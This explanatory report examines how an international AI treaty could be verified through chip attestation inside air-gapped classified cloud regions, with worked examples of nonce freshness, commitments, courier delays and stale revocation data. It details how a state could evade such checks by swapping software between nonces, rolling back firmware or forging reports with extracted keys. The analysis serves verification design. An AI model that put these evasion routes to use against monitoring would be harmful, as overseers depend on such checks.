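# Verifying an AI treaty inside air-gapped classified cloud regions

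## What a treaty verifier needs and what an air gap forbids

An international AI agreement would limit how states and companies train or use the most capable AI systems. Verification means checking that the parties keep to those limits. Several proposals would use AI chips, the specialized processors in AI data centers, for part of this work. A chip would keep a record of what it ran, prove to an outsider which software controls it, or stop working unless someone renews its permission to run.

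These checks all involve messages between the chip and the verifier, but some of the computers a treaty would have to cover have no connection to anyone outside. Governments do secret and top-secret work in classified regions, which are sets of cloud data centers accredited for such work. These regions are air-gapped, meaning that no network connection of any kind links the systems inside to networks outside. Data crosses only by controlled transfer, for example on a disk that security officers examine. The air gap exists to keep foreign governments out and secrets in, and the people who guard the region would see a treaty verifier as a foreign government trying to get in and take information out.

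### The diplomatic position

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China has announced an AI agreement that relies on hardware verification, or negotiations toward one. They have announced a dialogue, which Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September would meet by November ("super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI). The official statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, plus a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, before the two presidents met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed the dialogue's aims, which do not include inspecting chips: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced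 models, keeping human judgment in control, and alerting each other to serious incidents.

The November 19 meeting in Shenzhen added little that anyone can check. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails but did not say what they were. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected an incident notification mechanism but no comprehensive AI governance.

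Researchers have gone much further than the diplomats. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. Verification is a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust one another. In October 2026 more than two dozen academics proposed that chipmakers switch for about ten years to chips that can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones (Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*). Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) surveyed verification options for the United States and China in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They found that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and they expect that it will take further research and testing to find arrangements both sides could accept.

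### Why a state would want evidence from another state's chips

Rivalry is the motive for verification. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, describes competitors who would all prefer to test more carefully, or to forgo some dangerous models, but cannot tell whether the others are being equally cautious. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through formal peer review, adds that a state that restrains itself alone can weaken its own AI industry and still face the hazards of systems that others built carelessly.

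A large data center is hard to hide, but observers outside it can't see what it is used for. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit requires the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in code and data. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem, since the same types of centrifuge can produce uranium for reactors and for bombs. Chips are still the most convenient input to count, because frontier training needs thousands of specialized processors for months. Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up too little space.

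Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job according to what the other side has reported. The verifier has to confirm that declared computing took place as described and that it complied with the rules, since an accurate report can still describe a violation. It also has to rule out undeclared computing, both in known data centers and in ones that nobody reported. A cheater needs only one gap, so they estimate a regime's chance of catching a violation as roughly that of its weakest check, leaving aside cases where someone spreads small violations over several checks.

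A classified region makes that weakest check harder. If its owner acknowledges the buildings but reports nothing about the work inside, the verifier can confirm every declaration from the country's commercial data centers and still not know whether a forbidden training run has moved behind the air gap.

Both works borrow two terms from computer security. The prover must show that it complies, and the verifier checks. A prover can be a company or a government, and a verifier can be a rival government or an international body. Shavit assumes that the prover is a covert adversary, which may gain by breaking the rules but will try only if it can still appear compliant. This makes the verifier's task much easier, because it needs only a high chance of detecting cheating, not a way to make cheating impossible. Late detection may be enough, since a prover who expects exposure will not start. In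 Shavit's design, chips occasionally save snapshots of the model weights in their memory, and inspectors use them to look for violations over the past few months.

The assumption that a state is a covert adversary fails if the state no longer minds exposure once it has the model it wanted. This matters for disconnected chips because every week of delay in the evidence gives such a state a head start. A covert adversary can also cite the air gap as an innocent reason not to answer. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume guilt when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption is harder to defend when a security law that predates the treaty forbids the prover to answer.

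Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself if states built it fully. Security features inside AI chips could log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. Network taps could copy the data that chips exchange, so that analysts can look for discrepancies with the declared work. Analog sensors, such as power meters, could help estimate the total amount of computing, while separate secured chips test whether the declared work is reproducible and adds up to that total. The remaining three layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the first three layers until research makes substantial progress. The last three rely on people and could start with less preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends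 on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

### One attestation, step by step

Much of the chip layer depends on attestation, a statement about a device's identity and software state, signed with a key held in the device. (The word also has looser uses: RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies it to assurances about a model's performance or fairness.) The chip first needs secure boot, a feature that aims to let it start only with approved system software. Over a network, one exchange runs like this:

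1. The verifier generates a long random number and sends it to the chip. This is the nonce, a number used once.
2. The chip collects its measurements. A measurement is a short fingerprint of a piece of firmware or configuration, which protected circuitry computes as the chip starts up.
3. The chip combines the nonce and the measurements in one report and signs it with its private key. The prover cannot read this key, at least if the hardware works as intended.
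4. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificate chain. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain key belongs to a certain device. The manufacturer vouches for the chip's key with a key of its own, and so on up to a root key that the verifier already trusts.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with known-good values, a list of fingerprints for approved software.
6. The verifier consults revocation data: current lists of keys, certificates or firmware versions that nobody should trust any longer, perhaps because an attacker extracted a key or a researcher found a flaw.

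The nonce provides freshness, the assurance that a report describes the present state. Without a nonce, a prover could record one accurate report, load different software, and replay the recording for years. The nonce lets the verifier confirm that the chip signed the report after the nonce was created and before the report arrived. Over an online connection, that interval can be a few seconds.

A successful exchange shows which system software controlled a particular chip at one moment, but not which models the chip trained last month. To show what the chip did, the approved software must keep and sign records of its activity, which is why Baker and colleagues treat secure boot as a prerequisite for the rest of the chip layer. Where possible, they would add Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that can run an agreed test on secret models and data and release only the result, such as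 a pass or a fail. However, they give reasons to expect that attackers could hack the current versions.

It also matters who holds the root key at the top of the chain. In typical designs, the chip's manufacturer approves the software. If the chips in an American classified region come from an American company, a Chinese verifier who follows the chain to the top will find a key held by that company. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer the authority to approve software to a verifier of the parties' choice, but that change should be made before the chips go behind the air gap.

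Signatures can also become less secure over time. In late 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #197* that US agencies and several large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Software on an ordinary server can switch methods with an update, but a signing key that the manufacturer fixed in silicon may not be replaceable, and a forged signature would pass steps 3 and 4.

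### Hashes and commitments

The fingerprints in an attestation are hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 32 bytes in the common SHA-256 standard. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash or to recover an arbitrary file from its hash.

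These properties let a prover commit to a record without revealing it. The prover hashes the record today, hands over the hash and keeps the record. If a dispute comes up a year later, the prover shows the record to an agreed reader, who hashes it again and compares the two hashes. They will differ if the record has been edited. If outsiders could guess the record, the prover has to mix in a secret random value *r*, so that the commitment to a record *m* is *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*). Otherwise, if a log entry can only be "training" or "idle", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. A prover with many records can hash them in pairs, hash the resulting hashes in pairs, and continue until one value remains. That value commits the prover to the whole collection, and the prover can later reveal one record without revealing the others.

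A cryptographic commitment is attractive for an air-gapped site because its 32 bytes can leave now while the sensitive record stays inside. But the commitment only fixes what the prover wrote down, and that log could be false. The method therefore needs a trustworthy recorder inside the site, and someone must eventually be allowed to open the record.

### The example region

A hypothetical region illustrates the delays. It holds 10,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a data-center AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The chips communicate freely with one another and with servers inside the region, but no network link leads out. Every Monday a courier brings disks in and takes disks out. Security officers need time to examine what arrives, so the answer to a question delivered one Monday leaves the following Monday.

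Each chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. If the chips run at 40 percent of that peak, the region performs 10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 604,800 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in the week between two courier visits. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This region would reach that amount in a little over four weeks, during which the courier would visit four times.

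Whether a treaty would cover the region depends on where negotiators set the threshold. Baker and colleagues count thousands of high-end chips working for several months as large-scale, a definition that 10,000 chips would easily meet. They also say it may be practical to watch only much bigger operations, perhaps those with hundreds of thousands of chips. The region would then not be monitored unless its owner combined it with computing elsewhere.

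The six steps of attestation still work here, but slowly. If the verifier issues a nonce on Monday morning, in time for the weekly courier, the signed report comes back seven days later. A nonce issued on Monday afternoon misses the courier, so its report takes almost fourteen days. The verifier then knows that the chip ran approved software at some moment between the two visits, but not which moment. The prover also knows that no new nonce will arrive until the next Monday. A prover who can change the software without leaving a trace could therefore answer on Monday evening and run something else for the rest of the week. Unlike an online verifier, one that relies on the courier can't send a new nonce at any minute without warning.

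### Four messages and five questions

Attestation is one of several exchanges that a treaty might require. The four kinds of messages are shown here with rough sizes for the example region, assuming 10 kilobytes per attestation report, including its certificates, and one kilobyte per license.

| Message | Direction | Examples | Rough size for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | In | Nonces, demands for a particular log | 320 kilobytes for one nonce per chip |
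| Evidence | Out | Commitments, attestation reports, logs | 32 bytes for a single commitment, 100 megabytes for attestation reports, 800 terabytes for the full contents of memory |
| Licenses | In | Signed permissions to run for a limited time or amount of work | 10 megabytes |
| Updates and revocation data | In | New firmware, lists of withdrawn keys | Megabytes to gigabytes |

Whether a message can cross the air gap depends on how late it can arrive, how large it is, what it reveals, who reads it, and what happens if it stops arriving.

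Delay harms some messages far more than others. A commitment that arrives a week late still fixes the record from the day the verifier receives it. Revocation data becomes less useful each day, though how much this matters depends on where reports are checked. If the verifier checks them outside the region, it has the current revocation lists and only the evidence is old. If a server inside checks them, the courier has to bring in the lists, so the server keeps accepting a key that the manufacturer revokes on Tuesday until the following Monday at the earliest.

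The amount of data is mostly a problem for the officers who review the disks. A courier could carry 800 terabytes in a case, but no officer could read that much, and none would approve its release without reading it.

How much a message reveals depends on more than its length. Baker and colleagues regard reports on the use of computing as highly sensitive, since they would contain model weights and algorithms, and reports on the ownership of chips as less so. They recall that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. An intelligence agency, though, may treat even the number of chips in a region as secret. Very short messages can also be hard to check. A hash looks like random noise, so an officer who sees 32 unreadable bytes on an outgoing disk cannot tell whether they are a commitment or a piece of an encryption key that someone wants to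 smuggle out.

The choice of who or what reads the chip's data can ease this conflict. A foreign inspector, a cleared body of the prover's own state and a sealed machine that returns only a verdict could each receive different material from the same chip. A reader closer to the prover can see more, but the other parties have less reason to believe what it reports.

The effect of an interruption depends on which of the four kinds of message stops. If requests or evidence stop, the chips keep running but the verifier can no longer monitor them. Baker and colleagues suggest a graded response to such ambiguous signs, from requesting clarification to investigating more closely to temporarily pausing the cluster. If licenses stop, the chips stop too, possibly during a military crisis, so a government has good reason to refuse any license that a foreign party can withhold. If updates stop, there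 is no immediate effect, but the chips keep running firmware with flaws that outsiders have already published, and their signed reports look as sound as before.

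## How top-secret cloud regions are cut off, and what still crosses

Classified cloud regions already take in software updates and release some files, so verifying a treaty would not require a new way across the air gap. Treaty messages would have to go through procedures that security officers already follow, which are much stricter for data going out than for data coming in.

### Existing regions

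Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened Top Secret-East for US intelligence and defense agencies in 2014. AWS calls the region the first air-gapped commercial cloud with accreditation for classified work. Top Secret-West followed in 2021, more than 1,000 miles away. AWS has two more regions for secret work, one level below top secret. According to AWS's *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025*, the first opened in 2017 and the second, Secret-West, went live on October 22, 2025.

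AWS promises "complete physical and network isolation" for its top-secret cloud, and round-the-clock support from US citizens with security clearances. Microsoft's *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions* describes an equivalent cloud with several air-gapped regions in different parts of the country. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021) adds that Microsoft's classified clouds have their own data centers, staff who are US citizens, and fiber separate from the commercial network.

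Google and Oracle sell isolated clouds that a customer can install in its own building. In April 2024, Palmer's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* announced that US intelligence agencies could use Google's version for secret and top-secret work. Google or a partner can run it, and customers can choose the operators' citizenship and clearances (Google Cloud, *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*). With Oracle Cloud Isolated Region, the customer or a partner supplies the operators. Oracle (2026) estimates that a region needs about 50 operators at first and takes about 12 months to build.

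Oracle's smallest version takes up about 12 square meters, and the company markets it as affordable for any country. A site that small could not hold the 10,000 chips of the example region, but customers can expand it, and Oracle advertises clusters for large-scale model training. A treaty verifier therefore can't assume that classified AI computing will stay in a few well-known American data centers. The small staff would also limit the whistleblower programs and interviews that Baker and colleagues propose, since they could draw on only about 50 operators, all chosen by the government under inspection or its partner.

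A government official has to authorize each of these regions before it can handle secrets. AWS and Microsoft cite Intelligence Community Directive 503, under which US intelligence agencies assess the risks of a computer system and decide whether to accept them. Microsoft's top-secret facilities also meet Directive 705, the standard for rooms where people may handle the most sensitive intelligence. The Defense Department has its own scale of impact levels, in which Level 6 covers secret data. Breaking Defense (2026) describes Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Microsoft lists a Level 6 authorization for its secret cloud, and Google Cloud has announced one for its air-gapped product.

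An authorization applies to the system that officials examined, so they would probably have to examine it again if a treaty added a monitoring device or a new kind of outgoing message. The cloud provider may also not allow the device. In a whitepaper on moving data between security levels, AWS (2020) told customers that they could not place their own hardware in its data centers.

These air-gapped regions still have network connections. Microsoft describes its top-secret regions as natively connected to classified networks, and both Microsoft and AWS offer private high-speed links to customers' sites. Analysts reach AWS's region from accredited rooms with government-approved connections. AWS reports that getting such access can take a contractor more than three years by the traditional route, but that a partner company now rents out finished rooms so that approved firms can connect within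 weeks.

These links could make verification easier. A chip's report could travel over the classified network to another secure building in the same country within seconds, where a cleared national body could read it without anyone having to lower its classification. The difficult step is sending the report, or a conclusion drawn from it, to a foreign reader outside the classified network. The example region has no links at all, so it's a harder case than the regions Microsoft describes.

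### Software coming in

Suppose the maker of the example region's chips publishes a firmware fix. An operator on the low side, the less classified side of the boundary, first downloads the fix and its checksum, a hash the publisher computed from the original file. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* tells customers to have a computer with internet access for this step, plus an external hard drive or thumb drive to carry the software.

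The operator then scans the package. *Data transfers* (2025), a set of rules from Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, requires a scan for malicious and active content on every manual import, whatever the system's classification. A package that fails goes into quarantine until someone reviews it. If it passes, the courier takes the drive inside, where staff on the high side compute the checksum again and compare it with the original. A match shows that the file did not change on the way, but not who wrote it, so the chips should also check the manufacturer's signature before they install anything. For the small portable version of its air-gapped cloud, Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* tells operators to load the files onto a dedicated laptop and run an update command, which includes preflight checks. Finally, staff log the transfer.

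A cross-domain solution can replace the courier. It is an approved device or process that inspects data and passes it between networks of different classification. AWS describes two types. A data guard is a hardened server that has a separate network card for each side and checks all traffic against a set of rules. A data diode lets data flow in one direction only. It is usually a single strand of optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so the receiving side has no hardware to send anything back.

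AWS runs a service called AWS Diode that delivers data into its classified regions. The sender puts files into ordinary cloud storage, and the service moves them across. It accepts compiled code, so a software team can use it to send updates. These details come from AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020), which now carries a warning that some of its content may be outdated.

The Defense Department has also begun to replace its couriers. Its Defense Information Systems Agency used to burn CDs to move software between unclassified and secret systems, but now has approval to use an AWS cross-domain solution instead (Mohseni, 2025, *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*). Oracle can deliver its own updates either through a cross-domain solution or "out-of-band", meaning by a separate channel such as a physical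 disk.

Licenses and revocation lists are small files that travel in the same direction as these updates, so either route could carry them. But even a fix that crosses in a minute has no effect until an operator installs it, and Oracle describes patching in its isolated regions as infrequent.

A diode would only partly help with nonces. OPSWAT's *Cross-Domain Transfer (Data Diode)*, documentation from a company that makes such devices, warns that the sender gets no acknowledgment of delivery. If the example region had an inward diode, a verifier could send a new nonce at any time but would not know it had arrived until the courier brought out the answer. A prover could also ignore nonces from Tuesday to Saturday, load the approved software on Sunday, and sign all the answers before the courier came on Monday. To catch this, the verifier would need a trustworthy clock inside the region.

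(Strictly speaking, a region with a diode isn't air-gapped, since a diode is a network connection. Providers use the word more loosely, for a region with no link to the internet.)

### A file going out

Moving files out is slower than moving them in because a leak cannot be undone and is harder to check for than malicious software. A scanner can look for malicious software in incoming files because it is a known type of problem, but only someone who knows what the secrets are can judge whether an outgoing file contains one.

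The steps below combine Australia's rules for secret and top-secret government systems with the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) rules for defense contractors. Intelligence agencies may apply stricter rules in their own regions.

1. Someone on the high side puts the file into a permitted format. DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent Authorization Form* (2020) lists plain text, HTML, and three image formats (JPEG, BMP and GIF).
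2. A person who knows the subject and its classification rules checks that the file contains nothing too secret for its destination.
3. A trustworthy source, such as the chief information security officer or a delegate, authorizes the export and signs the file digitally. This is an Australian requirement.
4. A data transfer agent copies the file onto a disk. DCSA's *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)* explains that only these agents may copy data from a classified system to removable media. For transfers from high to low, and only for those, two authorized people must be physically present during the entire process.
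5. Staff validate the signature, look for protective markings, and search all the text for keywords. As with imports, a file that fails goes into quarantine.
6. Staff record the export, and at least once a month they check the complete log of transfers.

Until someone completes the US procedure, the disk counts as classified at the highest level of anything on the system it came from, so a disk holding only a 32-byte hash from a top-secret region counts as top secret.

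The review in the second step works only if a person can read the file. *Trusted Download*, an older US procedure from the Defense Security Service (DSS, DCSA's predecessor), required reviewers to check at least 20 percent of a large document in human-readable form. The example region produces 100 megabytes of attestation reports a week. At 3,000 characters a page, checking a fifth of that would mean reading about 6,700 pages, nearly all of them certificates and signatures that look like random characters. This would exhaust the reviewers and tell them nothing. Keyword searches would fail too, because a keyword in encrypted data doesn't appear as a word.

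A treaty file is also a problem because its final reader is foreign. Australia requires special procedures to keep data marked for Australian eyes only, or for release only to certain countries, out of unsuitable foreign systems. Most exports from a classified system stay within the same government or go to an ally, but an attestation report would go to a rival, or to an international body with the rival's citizens on its staff. The officer who signed for the report would be responsible for anything it revealed.

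A machine might be able to do the review instead, since cross-domain solutions can also move data outward. Department of the Army (2025) policy allows cloud services that transfer data from high to low, low to high, or both. But the officials who approve such systems are cautious. DCSA (2020) requires that the solution come from an approved list and that a Defense Department committee authorize its use before any data moves. The Department of the Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) finds past solutions deficient in their development, deployment and use, and directs the Army to follow stricter national requirements known as Raise the Bar.

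AWS adds that these systems block anything they don't recognize. That would stop an unfamiliar attestation report, but it would work for a message whose format never changes. A 32-byte commitment written in hexadecimal is a line of 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. A guard could be set to let one such line out every Monday and block everything else. The guard could not verify that the line was a real commitment, but it would limit a dishonest insider to smuggling out 32 bytes a week, or 1,664 bytes a year. That is enough for 52 encryption keys but far too little for a model's weights.

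The rule would take time to approve. AWS warns that changing a guard's message rules can be cumbersome once the system is authorized. Negotiators should therefore settle the exact format of each treaty message early, so that security officials only have to debate it once.

### What harmless-looking data would reveal

Security officers would object to leaks of routine operating data as well as documents, because that data can help a rival even when it doesn't reveal what the chips are working on.

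The number of chips is the simplest example. If every chip sends a report with its own certificate, the recipient can count the certificates. A year of reports would also show how fast the region was growing and when newer chips replaced old ones, which would give a fair idea of how much a government is spending on classified AI. A treaty might require states to declare the number of chips anyway, but they should agree to that openly rather than disclose it as a side effect of the attestation reports.

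Load over time is more sensitive. The example region normally performs about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations a week. Suppose this figure doubles in the week before a military operation because analysts are processing far more satellite images. The rival learns nothing at the time, but afterwards it can connect the jump to the operation and treat the next doubling as a warning.

Reboot times can show when users arrive or leave. Oracle wipes and reinstalls a server's firmware whenever it assigns the server or creates an account for a new customer organization, so a cluster of restarts might mean that another agency has started using the region. The firmware versions in the same reports would show an attacker which published flaws they could still exploit in a region that patches infrequently.

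Even a model's size can leak through a log that records which chips work together, because a model too large for one chip has to be spread over several. Eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold 640 gigabytes. At two bytes per parameter (a number the model learns in training), a model on eight chips can have at most 320 billion parameters, and somewhat fewer in practice because the chips need memory for other data. If the groups grow from 8 chips to 32, an outsider can guess that the agency has received a much larger model.

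Small disclosures like these also add up. The Department of the Army's *Data Aggregation Framework* (2025) tells staff to assess the risks whenever they combine data, including metadata such as times and file sizes. Under a treaty, an officer who reviews the fortieth weekly disk should therefore also consider the previous 39, since the foreign party still has copies. A series of disks that are each harmless alone can reveal an intelligence agency's work patterns.

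A commitment avoids most of this because its length doesn't depend on how many chips there are or what they do, but the verifier learns nothing from it until someone opens the record. Attestation reports contain more information that the verifier can check immediately, but a rival could analyze that information too.

### How much AI computing the regions hold

Published plans for classified regions go far beyond the few hundred AI chips that a treaty could safely ignore, though the regions may once have been that small. In late 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for the US government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. Construction is due to start in 2026. Amazon plans to offer both its own AI chips and Nvidia's, and it lists model training among the services.

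An H100-class chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling. At that rate, the example region uses 14 megawatts. 1.3 gigawatts would power more than 900,000 such chips, or about 90 example regions. Newer chips draw more power but also do more work, so these figures are only a rough guide to scale.

Not all of that capacity will be behind an air gap. Amazon's figure covers its top-secret and secret regions together with GovCloud, a separate set of regions for sensitive but unclassified government work, without a breakdown. Even if the classified regions received a tenth, that would be 130 megawatts, or about 93,000 H100-class chips. Training one model together at the example region's efficiency, those chips would reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about three days, and the courier might not visit during that time.

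The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the War Department, is moving frontier models onto its classified networks. On May 1, 2026, it announced agreements with seven companies (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* now lists eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. They are to provide AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7, for uses such as combining data and supporting commanders' decisions. According to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, Oracle's 10 existing cloud regions for the US government and its customers include top-secret environments. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, last reviewed in April 2026, lists GPU servers and three Gemini models as authorized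 for secret work.

Anthropic was not part of the May agreements. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models without restriction for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and in March the department designated it a supply-chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the department was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other companies' models, including versions tuned for military use. A classified network can therefore replace one frontier model with another within months. A verifier who approved a fixed list of models would have to keep revising it, and would learn something about military plans from each revision.

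Most of these announcements concern running or adapting existing models, whereas many proposed treaties would restrict training new frontier models. Amazon and Oracle both advertise the means to train models in isolated regions, but nothing they have published shows that anyone has trained a frontier model there. The verifier's concern is that the hardware for such training is coming to places that outsiders can't inspect.

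Much else about these regions is not public. The War Department's release doesn't give the number of chips, the sites or the names of the models. The Pentagon did not immediately answer Noury's question about the financial terms, and MeriTalk notes that Amazon didn't give the locations of its new data centers or a detailed construction schedule. Even basic contract records can be hard to get. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on documents about the military's work with four AI companies, which Biddle's news outlet had to sue to obtain.

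This secrecy leaves a foreign verifier with little to compare a declaration against. If the United States declared that a top-secret region held 10,000 chips, the verifier could look for contradictions in satellite images, power use and chip purchases, but Amazon's published total of 1.3 gigawatts would be too coarse to help. One percent of that total is 13 megawatts, almost enough to power the whole 10,000-chip region. Amazon could shift that much capacity from GovCloud to its top-secret regions without changing any figure it has published.

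## Attestation and location checks that depend on a network

Because a verifier can learn so little from published figures, it would want evidence from the chips. Nvidia's data-center chips can already sign a report about their software, and the company has begun to offer a tool that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it exchanges messages with a distant server. Both normally rely on Nvidia's servers. Signed reports can still work behind an air gap, with older data and weaker guarantees, but the location estimate can't, because it needs a reply within milliseconds.

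### The services behind Nvidia's attestation

A signed report is only useful if someone checks it. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* lists three online services for this:

- The Remote Attestation Service receives the chip's evidence, checks it and returns a signed result.
- The Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service supplies the known-good values. A RIM is a file, signed by Nvidia, that holds the correct measurements for one version of the chip's driver or firmware.
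- A certificate service reports whether the certificate behind a RIM is still valid. It uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which a computer asks about a certificate and gets back a short signed answer.

Nvidia labels the arrangement that uses all three services "Most Secure" in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. Customers can instead compare the measurements on their own server, but the local verifier in Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* still contacts the RIM and OCSP services. Intel's attestation service can also use a local verifier for Nvidia chips. Intel explains that this replaces only the request to the Remote Attestation Service. The reference values and certificate status still come from Nvidia.

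The local verifier takes the addresses of these two services as settings, so an operator could point it to a server inside the region that holds copies of their data. Nvidia has a product for this called Trust Outpost. According to Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, it stores RIM and OCSP data on the customer's premises and suits air-gapped systems, but customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it.

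| Arrangement | Who compares the measurements | What has to come from Nvidia during a check | Use behind an air gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Attestation Service | Nvidia | The verdict itself | Impossible |
| Local verifier, online | The operator | RIM files and certificate status | Impossible |
| Local verifier with stored copies, or Trust Outpost | The operator | Nothing while the copies remain valid | Possible with regular deliveries |

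### A week's supply of files

For the example region, someone on the low side has to prepare a disk every Monday. The RIM files are the easy part to prepare, because chips with the same driver and firmware share the same reference values, so a few files can serve all 10,000 chips. A wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body, describes a public service where anyone can list and download Nvidia's RIM files. Copying the whole catalog would be safer than copying only the files the region needs, because a selection would show Nvidia which versions the region runs. The Remote Attestation Service would reveal much more, since Nvidia collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each chip that uses its attestation service.

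Certificate status is harder to copy. A computer that queries an OCSP server about a certificate can include a nonce, but a response recorded on Monday can't contain a nonce that the local verifier generates on Thursday. The verifier therefore has to skip the nonce check and rely on the date in the response. The response may also expire. If it lasts only one day, the region's operators must either accept expired responses for most of the week or persuade Nvidia to sign longer-lasting ones.

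Even valid copies get old. If officers take a day to examine Monday's disk, the server uses the disk's files from Tuesday until the following Tuesday, when they are eight days old. If the courier misses a visit, the files are fifteen days old when they are replaced.

### A flaw published on day two

Suppose the courier comes on day zero, and on day two a researcher publishes a serious flaw in the firmware that all 10,000 chips use. Nvidia revokes the certificate behind that version's RIM within hours, and online verifiers start rejecting the version. The server inside the region still has the files from day zero, so it accepts the flawed version until at least day seven, and every report made inside looks sound. In those five days the region can perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

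The damage depends on the flaw. If it lets an operator run altered software while the chip reports the correct measurements, the reports from those five days are unreliable, but a firmware fix makes later ones useful again. If the flaw exposes the chip's private key, a firmware fix isn't enough, because anyone who already copied the key can keep signing false reports on another computer. The verifier then has to stop trusting the chip until it has a new key, and some chips may have no way to get one.

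An operator could also install the fix on day seven and return to the flawed version the next day. Rollback protection, which stops a chip from loading older firmware, is meant to prevent this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that H100s appear to have such protection, but that it is probably not secure enough in its current form and that states may need new chips.

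Once the server loads the new revocation data from the day-seven disk, all 10,000 chips fail the check until operators update them. An intelligence agency would be unlikely to stop work for that, particularly in regions where patching is infrequent, as Oracle says it is in its own. A treaty would probably have to allow a grace period, but even in 30 days the chips could perform about 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

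Faster deliveries would shorten the delay after publication, but they wouldn't help if the prover's own intelligence agency had found the flaw a year earlier and kept it secret.

### Proof for the operator and proof for a foreign verifier

This setup can give a cleared operator inside the region fairly good assurance. The operator's server can create its own nonces, one a minute if necessary, so the reports are only seconds old, although the revocation data is older. This helps the operator detect tampering with the chips by someone else.

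A foreign verifier can't rule out tampering on the basis of a "success" message from the operator's server, because the operator controls the server and could edit the message. The operator could also feed the server files that are genuine but out of date. Nvidia's signature prevents anyone from forging a RIM, but last year's RIM and last year's certificate-status response still carry genuine signatures. Nvidia says its RIM service improves security by keeping the reference values out of reach of an attacker who has broken into the customer's systems. A region that relies on stored copies loses this advantage.

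Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service signs its results, so a foreign government that trusted Nvidia could accept a result that the operator passed on. Without that service, the foreign verifier needs the chips' certificates and their original reports, signed in response to the verifier's own nonces. It can then do the comparison on its own computers with current revocation data. It can also keep the reports and recheck them whenever someone publishes a new flaw, which partly makes up for the delay.

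This option sends out far more information than a yes or no from the operator. Security officers have good reason to refuse it because the original reports identify every chip.

### What a report carried out by courier proves

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier can learn from a report, including the driver version, the version of the firmware that starts the chip, whether the measurements match the RIM, and whether the nonce is the one the verifier sent. With a weekly courier, these items don't show which day of the week the chip signed the report.

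If the flaw from day two exposes private keys, a report signed on day one is probably still good, but one signed on day six could be a forgery. The verifier can't tell when a report was signed, because both contain the same nonce and a forger can write any date into the file, so it has to discard the entire week's reports.

A commitment could narrow the interval:

1. The courier brings in a single nonce, written as a line of 64 characters. Each chip combines it with its own serial number to get a unique value.
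2. The chips sign their reports, and a server hashes all 10,000 into one value.
3. The courier leaves the same afternoon with that value, another line of 64 characters.
4. The reports follow a week later, after officers have reviewed them.

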